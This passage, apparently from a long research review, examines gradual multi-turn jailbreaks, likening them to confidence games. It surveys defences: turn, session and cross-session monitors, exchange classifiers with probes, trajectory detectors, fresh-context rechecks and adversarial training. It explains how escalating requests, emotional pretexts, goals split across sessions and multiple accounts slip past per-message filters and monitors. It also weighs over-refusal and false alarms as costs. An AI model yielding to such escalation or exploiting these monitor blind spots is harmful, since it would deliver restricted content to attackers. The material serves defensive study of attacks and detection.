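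That looks more like acting out a known result than giving in to pressure. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports a related case in which ChatGPT and Qwen models copied a human preference for one currency over another. When copying cost nothing, 37.5 per cent of their choices followed the human preference, and the share fell as the cost rose. That decline doesn't establish what caused the copying, because a person may also give up a mild preference when it becomes expensive.

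Huang and colleagues looked for a cause inside two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They recorded the models' activations after prompts that recommended a mental shortcut and after prompts that warned against it. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction v. They then changed the activations h while the model worked, by the rule

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. For the family of biases that includes sunk cost, this reduced the share of biased answers by 27.9 per cent on average.

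A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart 99.8 per cent of the time for the same family. But the prompts contained different advice, so the classifier may only have detected which advice the model had been given. The researchers noticed this kind of problem in an earlier version of the experiment and tried to fix it by giving both prompts the same structure.

The controls give a stronger reason for doubt, because random directions also reduced bias and the learned directions did only 1.6 per cent better. On Qwen, the setting that worked best against the judgement biases also lowered scores on tests of ordinary ability by 19 percentage points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in general, and the experiment provides little evidence of an internal state specific to sunk costs.

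The same caution applies to emotions. A model that can write a frightened character must use some information about fear, so finding a direction in its activations that corresponds to fear would not be surprising. To show that this direction works like an emotion, researchers would have to show that increasing or decreasing it changes the model's decisions the way fear changes people's, and that random changes of the same size to the activations do not.

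Lu and colleagues measured an internal drift in models during emotional, therapy-like conversations, but their axis measures only how assistant-like a reply is. A model could move along it without having anything that corresponds to sadness or fear.

### Emotional appeals

Emotional appeals could help a jailbreak even if the model has no emotions. In the spoiler case, suppose a reader writes that her dying mother has begun the novel and wants to know how it ends. If the bot then reveals the murderer, sympathy is only one possible reason. The message also gives the request an honest purpose and explains why it can't wait, and either could make an answer more likely.

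To separate the effects of the facts and the emotional tone, researchers would need to test two more messages: one with the same facts in a flat tone, and one that is just as emotional but gives no relevant reason. If the flat message worked as well as the original, the facts accounted for the original's effect. If the emotional message worked, its tone probably mattered.

The persuasion experiments tested related cues but did not isolate emotion. Removing pressure or rapport from Blueprint made little difference, and Meincke and colleagues found that urgency and praise each raised compliance by less than ten percentage points. Models may respond to such cues because people in their training text do, or because developers train them to be considerate towards users in distress.

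Con artists and jailbreak attackers use emotion differently. When the supposed secretary burst in to say that Norfleet might lose his winnings, he was making Norfleet fear for himself. A jailbreak attacker usually describes a danger to someone other than the model, such as the user. A model trained to care about users might therefore respond much like a kind stranger, who can be fooled without being afraid.

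### Whether anything is felt

None of these experiments can show whether a model feels anything. Lehr and colleagues assume that a language model can't experience the discomfort that goes with dissonance in people, and Huang and colleagues assume that models have no minds or subjective experience. Their experiments don't test either assumption. Bose's negative result on sunk costs fits the idea that models lack anything like pride or regret, but Bose says a behavioural test can't establish this.

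Positive results have the same limit. GPT-4o's response to choice does not show that it felt uncomfortable about the essay, any more than a convincing letter of apology shows that its writer is sorry. Both people who believe that models may have feelings and people who are sure they don't would need other evidence.

Emotions matter more to the harm a con or jailbreak does than to how it works. Norfleet's distress was part of the harm the swindlers did to him. If a model felt something similar during a jailbreak, that would raise a moral question about how people treat it, but a developer couldn't predict from the feeling alone whether the attack would succeed.

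### When the model has spent nothing

A model that has answered nine messages has given up nothing of its own. The operator paid for the computing, and the user spent the time. The model therefore loses no more by refusing the tenth message than by refusing the first.

Still, a record of past effort could influence a model because the record is part of its input. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested this with models that answer questions by searching a small collection of invented documents. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The curator's biography leads to the answer, but a false trail leads through the organising committee to an unrelated company.

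Xiao and Yu put ten searches along the false trail into the model's history, as though the model had already made them. In a control condition, the history contained ten searches on irrelevant documents, with about the same total length. The model could then search or open a document up to 12 times in total, and Xiao and Yu recorded whether it ever switched to the productive trail.

The second column of the table shows how much less often models switched after the false trail than after the irrelevant searches. The third column comes from a separate test, in which models read a summary that presented the false trail as either their own work or a previous assistant's. Positive numbers in that column mean models switched more often when the work was presented as someone else's, as a sunk-cost effect would predict. Both columns are in percentage points.

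| Model | Drop in switching after the false trail | Extra switching when the work was someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | −3.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The false trail had a significant effect on eight of the nine models. Qwen3-Next switched every time when it had no earlier history, 87 per cent of the time after irrelevant searches, and 23.5 per cent of the time after the false trail. Xiao and Yu could not run this test on Claude Fable 5, because its safety layer blocked the invented search records.

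The results look like sunk cost, but the models had invested nothing, because the researchers had written the ten searches and did not count them towards the limit of 12. Describing the work as someone else's made no detectable difference to any model, although personal responsibility was central to Staw's result in people. But if nearly every run switched in that version of the test, there was little room for a difference.

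A simpler explanation is that the false trail, unlike the irrelevant searches, gave the models names and leads to follow. On that view, the models were continuing a line of enquiry, much as they continue other text. In an exploratory version of the experiment, rigged search results led the models to do the misguided work themselves. Models that later got unrigged results usually switched, but many runs ended first.

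A multi-turn jailbreak could work in the same way. Each answer adds material that the next one can continue, so a model may be unlikely to change course late in a long conversation, even though it would lose nothing by stopping. An observer could easily mistake this for a sunk-cost effect. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing only the amount of effort the conversation mentions. In the spoiler case, one reader might say she has worked on her essay for five minutes, and another for fifty hours. If the bot were more likely to reveal the ending to the second reader, it would be reproducing a sunk-cost pattern, though with the user's effort in place of its own.

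Such a test would also have to control how much of the task remained. Barkett and colleagues list closeness to completion among the explanations for escalation in people. Finishing a nearly complete task can be sensible, since the last step takes little effort and may bring all the benefit. An attacker who asks for only one missing paragraph may benefit from this whether or not the model's earlier effort influences it.

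The objection that a model has nothing to lose is weaker for agents with a fixed search budget. An agent that has used ten of its 12 searches can't get them back, and it could have used them elsewhere. Researchers could give an agent the same false trail in two conditions and deduct the ten searches from its budget in only one. If it had the same number of searches left in both, any difference in how often it changed direction would come from having used up part of its budget.

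## How can gradual attacks be detected and stopped?

A company that runs a model can defend against gradual attacks without knowing why they work, either by checking conversations with separate software or by training the model to resist. How well either defense works depends on how much of the conversation it covers.

### What a one-message filter misses

Suppose the publisher in the spoiler case puts a filter in front of its chatbot. The filter scores each message from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that the user is asking for the ending, and blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more. The table uses invented scores to compare this filter with one that also reads the conversation so far.

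| Turn | What the reader asks for | Score for the message alone | Score with the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The book's main themes | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | The characters most affected by guilt | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | How those two change by the last chapter | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | A longer version of the bot's last sentence | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The filter that scores one message at a time lets every message through. Adding up the scores wouldn't help, because they total only 0.30. The fourth message gets the reader the ending but scores almost nothing on its own.

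*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) gives another reason to check the conversation history. An assistant that searches the web may retrieve a page with hidden instructions, so harmful text can enter a conversation without the user typing it. A filter that checks only the user's latest message would miss that text.

### Turn, session and linked sessions

In their survey, Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes of observation for a monitor: the current turn, the full history of one session, and several sessions together. They match each scope to the attacks it can reveal but write less about what each one requires, so the last two columns of the table are a rough assessment.

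| Scope | What it can reveal | Computing cost | What it asks of users' privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | An openly harmful request or answer | Low, since the monitor reads each message once | Little, since nothing has to outlast the message |
| Session | A build-up within one conversation | Higher, since earlier text counts again at every turn | An automatic reading of the whole conversation |
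| Linked sessions | Parallel attempts at one goal, or a goal split into parts | Highest, since the monitor must also find the sessions that belong together | Records that outlast the conversation and identify an account |

A monitor that rereads the whole session after each of ten equally long turns reads 55 turns' worth of text instead of ten, although saving intermediate calculations avoids most of the repetition. Linking sessions by comparing every pair is impractical, because a service with a million conversations a day would have about 500 billion pairs. The service has to narrow the search, for instance to conversations from the same account, and may then miss an attacker who uses several accounts.

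The service already processes the whole conversation to produce each reply, so automatically checking the full session exposes little more unless the company stores the result or an employee reads it. Linking a user's separate sessions reduces privacy more. For example, someone who discussed a personal crisis in March might get a more guarded answer to a chemistry question in June, without knowing why.

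A monitor can assess a conversation while it is still under way. Li and colleagues suggest that it update a running estimate of risk as turns arrive and trigger a closer review once the estimate crosses a threshold. They would judge it partly by how early it raises an alarm and whether its assessment stays stable as more text comes in.

Confidence games show why it matters how much of an interaction an observer sees. Unless Norfleet told his banker the whole story, the banker knew only that a well-known rancher wanted $20,000, and knew nothing about the wallet, the mules or the exchange. A friend who had heard everything since the hotel lobby would have had a much better chance of recognising the con, even without knowing more about finance than Norfleet did. Romance scammers divide the evidence in a similar way when they move the conversation to a private app, because the dating site then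 has only the first messages and the bank has only the payment records.

### Classifiers that read the exchange

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) guard a model against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The original system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

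The output classifier checked the answer without the question, which made some answers hard to judge. In the spoiler case, a paragraph about why "he" could no longer live with himself looks harmless without the question that identifies him. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then, as the model writes, keeps checking the answer together with everything before it.

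This used about 50 per cent more computing than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing needed with a two-stage design, in which a classifier that uses little computing screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because flagged exchanges are checked again rather than refused.

Their final version uses a linear probe as the cheap stage. The probe reuses activations that the guarded model computes anyway. If ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, the probe's estimate is

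P(harmful | text up to t) = σ(w·ψₜ + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system adds the raw scores of the probe and the larger classifier, before σ, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

Gradual attacks make it harder to train a probe to detect harm, because each training label covers a whole conversation. If two conversations begin identically and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as half suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight in training to the places where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can rate a harmless opening as harmless and react only when the harm appears. They also average its scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

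Paid testers searched each version for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a field. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as complete as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
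|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell, but the evidence that robustness improved rests on very few events. If the older pair and the exchange classifier had been equally strong, chance alone would still have produced a result at least as favourable to the exchange classifier about 25 per cent of the time. For the final version, the probability is about 15 per cent. The comparison is also uneven because the bounties and the questions changed between rounds.

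Other results support the same conclusion, though. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Nobody found one that worked against the final version in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

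These figures cover all kinds of universal jailbreaks, so they don't measure gradual escalation separately. The classifiers also screen for only one group of subjects, so, as Anthropic intends, they would let through an attack like the Crescendo test that produced a swear word.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed for gradual attacks. The detector first compresses each turn into a short list of numbers. A small second module then compares the turns and goes back to the detailed text only where necessary, which avoids running the whole conversation through a large model.

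On 14,038 test conversations, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged conversations that really were attacks, with recall R, the share of attacks flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Hu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, as a rival judge. It scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false-alarm rate. The researchers all work for Zscaler, a security company. An independent test on conversations from another source would make the result more convincing.

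### Why rare attacks make false alarms expensive

A high F1 score in a test can go with a poor detector in practice, because test collections contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Let r be the share of conversations that are attacks, d the share of attacks the detector catches, and f the share of harmless conversations it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

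Suppose a detector flags 94 per cent of attacks and 2 per cent of harmless conversations. If half of all conversations are attacks, 98 per cent of its alarms are correct, but if only one in a thousand is an attack, fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent raises that last figure to 65 per cent, so for a busy service, reducing false alarms can help more than catching a few extra attacks.

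A false-alarm rate of two per cent is realistic for a research detector. One design choice lowered the rate for Hu and colleagues' detector by 2.26 percentage points, so without it the detector must have flagged at least 2.26 per cent of harmless conversations.

Anthropic's final system refused 0.05 per cent of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, so roughly 109 in every 110 of its alarms used some computing but did not lead to a refusal.

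Long conversations are more likely to include a wrongful refusal than this average suggests. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.05 per cent per exchange would give a harmless conversation of 100 exchanges a 5 per cent chance of at least one refusal.

In fact, errors cluster by subject. The original constitutional classifiers blocked an extra 3.4 per cent of chemistry-related queries that the model would have answered. A student who asked 20 such questions would have had about an even chance of being blocked at least once, again assuming independence. The newer system refuses much less overall, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

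A detector that responds to escalation itself can also mistake harmless conversations for attacks. Good teaching moves from the general to the specific, and a crime writer's questions get darker as the plot advances. Researchers therefore need to test the detector on harmless conversations that escalate, not only on small talk.

### Following the direction of a conversation

Some methods look at how a conversation moves instead of judging what it contains. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, turn each message into a list of numbers, so that messages on similar subjects get similar lists. If v₁ to v_N are the lists for a conversation of N messages, the conversation traces a path, with

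- length L = the sum of the steps ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖
- displacement D = ‖v_N − v₁‖
- directness = D / L

A chat that moves steadily toward one subject has a directness near 1, and one that wanders and returns has a directness near 0. Ozmen and Majumdar also measure timing, such as when unusual values occur, and train simple classifiers on all these features.

Researchers generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and tested whether classifiers could tell the successful attacks from the failed ones. About 70 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.99, which means that a randomly chosen success had about a 99 per cent chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5.

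Almost all of that came from differences in the length of the attacks. Successful attacks stopped once they had worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the eight-turn limit. Ozmen and Majumdar noticed this, and when they repeated the test on conversations cut to six turns, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

They also estimate how much of the original result was due to length. Under a simple statistical model, AUROC corresponds to a separation d between the two groups, and the contributions of length and shape add as squares:

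d² = d²(length) + d²(shape)

An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a separation of about 3.35, and an AUROC of 0.70 to about 0.74. Shape therefore accounts for 0.74² / 3.35², or roughly 5 per cent, of the square of the total separation.

The remaining signal appeared early, with an AUROC of 0.61 even when only the first two turns were used. With four turns, the AUROC was about 0.65, compared with 0.49 for Llama Guard. This comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because Llama Guard wasn't built to predict which attacks would later succeed, as this test required.

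Ozmen and Majumdar see this as a basis for early warning, but their test leaves out most of the attacks that a warning would need to catch. Cutting conversations to six turns excludes every attack that succeeded sooner, and the typical successful attack ended before the fourth turn was over. By the paper's percentages, about 640 of some 5,240 successful attacks remained, or one in eight.

A larger limitation is that every conversation in the experiment was an attack, so the results don't show how often the classifiers would flag ordinary users by mistake. The classifiers had some ability to tell which attacks would work, but only about 30 per cent of the attacks they predicted would succeed did, compared with 22 per cent of attacks picked at random.

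Related methods track risk more directly. *TRACE* (2026) mentions one that uses a barrier function from control theory, which engineers use to keep machines within safe limits. The function gives each state of a system a number that shows which side of the safety boundary it is on. In a dialogue, the state is a summary of the conversation so far, and the defence filters out any message that would move it across the boundary.

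*SpecGuard* (2026) lists several others. SafeDream accumulates a learned estimate of safety over the turns, and TurnGate looks for the earliest turn at which the answers together would give the user a harmful capability. TurnGate suits a goal split into innocent parts, provided they all arrive in one session. SpecGuard itself states violations as explicit rules about sequences, which a program can check. For the publisher's chatbot, such a rule might forbid describing a suspect's last scene once the bot has cut the list of suspects to two. People can inspect and correct a rule like that more easily than a learned path through thousands of dimensions, but someone has to think of the rule first.

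### Judging again in a fresh context

If the conversation history makes a harmful request look ordinary, the operator can judge the request or the answer without that history. One way is to rewrite the last message so that it stands alone and check whether the model would comply with it in a new session. In the spoiler case, the fourth turn would become a request for a paragraph on what the solicitor did and why he can't live with it. The publisher's chatbot would probably refuse that request.

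Bullwinkel and colleagues' results indirectly support this idea, since their probe usually rated an answer more harmful when most of the conversation was missing. The filter that caught two of the Crescendo attacks on Gemini shows that a separate check of the answer can work in practice.

Removing the conversation history also removes evidence. Cunningham and colleagues got better results by giving a classifier more context. Their finding is compatible with the case for a fresh start if the important difference is the judge's task. The guarded model has to continue the conversation, whereas an exchange classifier only has to assess it and is trained only to reach the right verdict. A fresh judge can therefore read the whole transcript, as long as it doesn't have to take part in the conversation.

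Rewriting a request can introduce errors. The program must identify what "that part" refers to, and a poor rewrite can make a harmless request sound sinister or a harmful one sound harmless. The check also needs at least one more model run, so it makes most sense for exchanges already flagged by a monitor that uses less computation.

An operator can stop a gradual attack on a model by deleting the conversation, which removes everything the attacker built up in it. The comparison with a con is misleading here, because someone who warns a mark has to change the mark's mind, and the mark may resist, as romance-scam victims often do.

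A person who has been warned about a con may recognise the next one, but deleting the conversation leaves the model no better prepared for another attempt, and the attacker may have learned from the failure. Deletion also discards the context that an honest user has spent an hour supplying. To make the protection last, the operator has to keep a record of the attack, restrict the account or retrain the model.

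### Training on multi-turn attacks

Safety training can include whole conversations. Developers use an attacking model to generate escalating dialogues, add a safe reply at the point where the request becomes harmful, and train the target model to be more likely to give that reply after the preceding turns. They also need to include long harmless conversations with helpful replies, or the target model might learn to treat length or a change of subject as a sign of danger.

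Unlike a monitor, protection trained into a model still works when someone runs the model on a private computer, unless the owner removes it. The main doubt is whether it works against attacks unlike those used in training. Circuit breakers stopped most new single-message attacks but did little against Crescendo. Training on many-shot attacks protected one small model well against attacks of the same general kind.

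OpenAI relied partly on such training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one in twelve requests still got through.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers describe a model's tests and safeguards at release in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two kinds of jailbreak test, both run without the classifiers that protect the model in public use.

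One OpenAI test uses a fixed set of attacks written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those models were bound to do badly on it, so the set can't be used to compare generations fairly. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise particular attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model it hadn't used to generate training data.

The other test uses adaptive attackers that read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. Their methods were quite different from those of the attackers used in training. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed, so even a model that resists 99 per cent of independent attempts would pass a 100-attempt test only 37 per cent of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, which is stronger evidence of general robustness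 than its results on the fixed set.

The card also covers long conversations with simulated users who show signs of mental distress or emotional dependence. The simulated user reacts to what the model writes, and OpenAI scores every reply from the model instead of only the last. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas tested. OpenAI published the share of messages that were safe, not the share of conversations that stayed safe throughout.

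OpenAI ran another set of conversations, about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals what the user may intend. It ran these with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. That is the widest of the three scopes in actual use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can also apply a stricter boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk, covering more subjects that have both harmless and harmful uses. A user flagged by mistake would presumably meet more refusals in every later conversation. According to the system card, users in general get fewer unnecessary refusals and safer answers to harmful requests than with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

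Anthropic reports less change in its models. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5, the model's multi-turn behaviour was similar to Opus 4.8's, and its rate of needless refusals was among the lowest of any recent model. It did better than Opus 4.8 on new multi-turn tests about elections. However, in conversations about harm reduction, such as advice on making a risky activity less dangerous, its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests to reflect new kinds of attack. It judged the model's overall performance comparable to Sonnet 4.6's, though a level score on harder tests could mean that the model improved.

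The Opus 5 card also compares the same model on Claude's own website, where it has standing instructions about safety, and through the API without them. The instructions improved its handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Companies that build on the model therefore can't assume that their product will resist a gradual attack as well as Anthropic's does.
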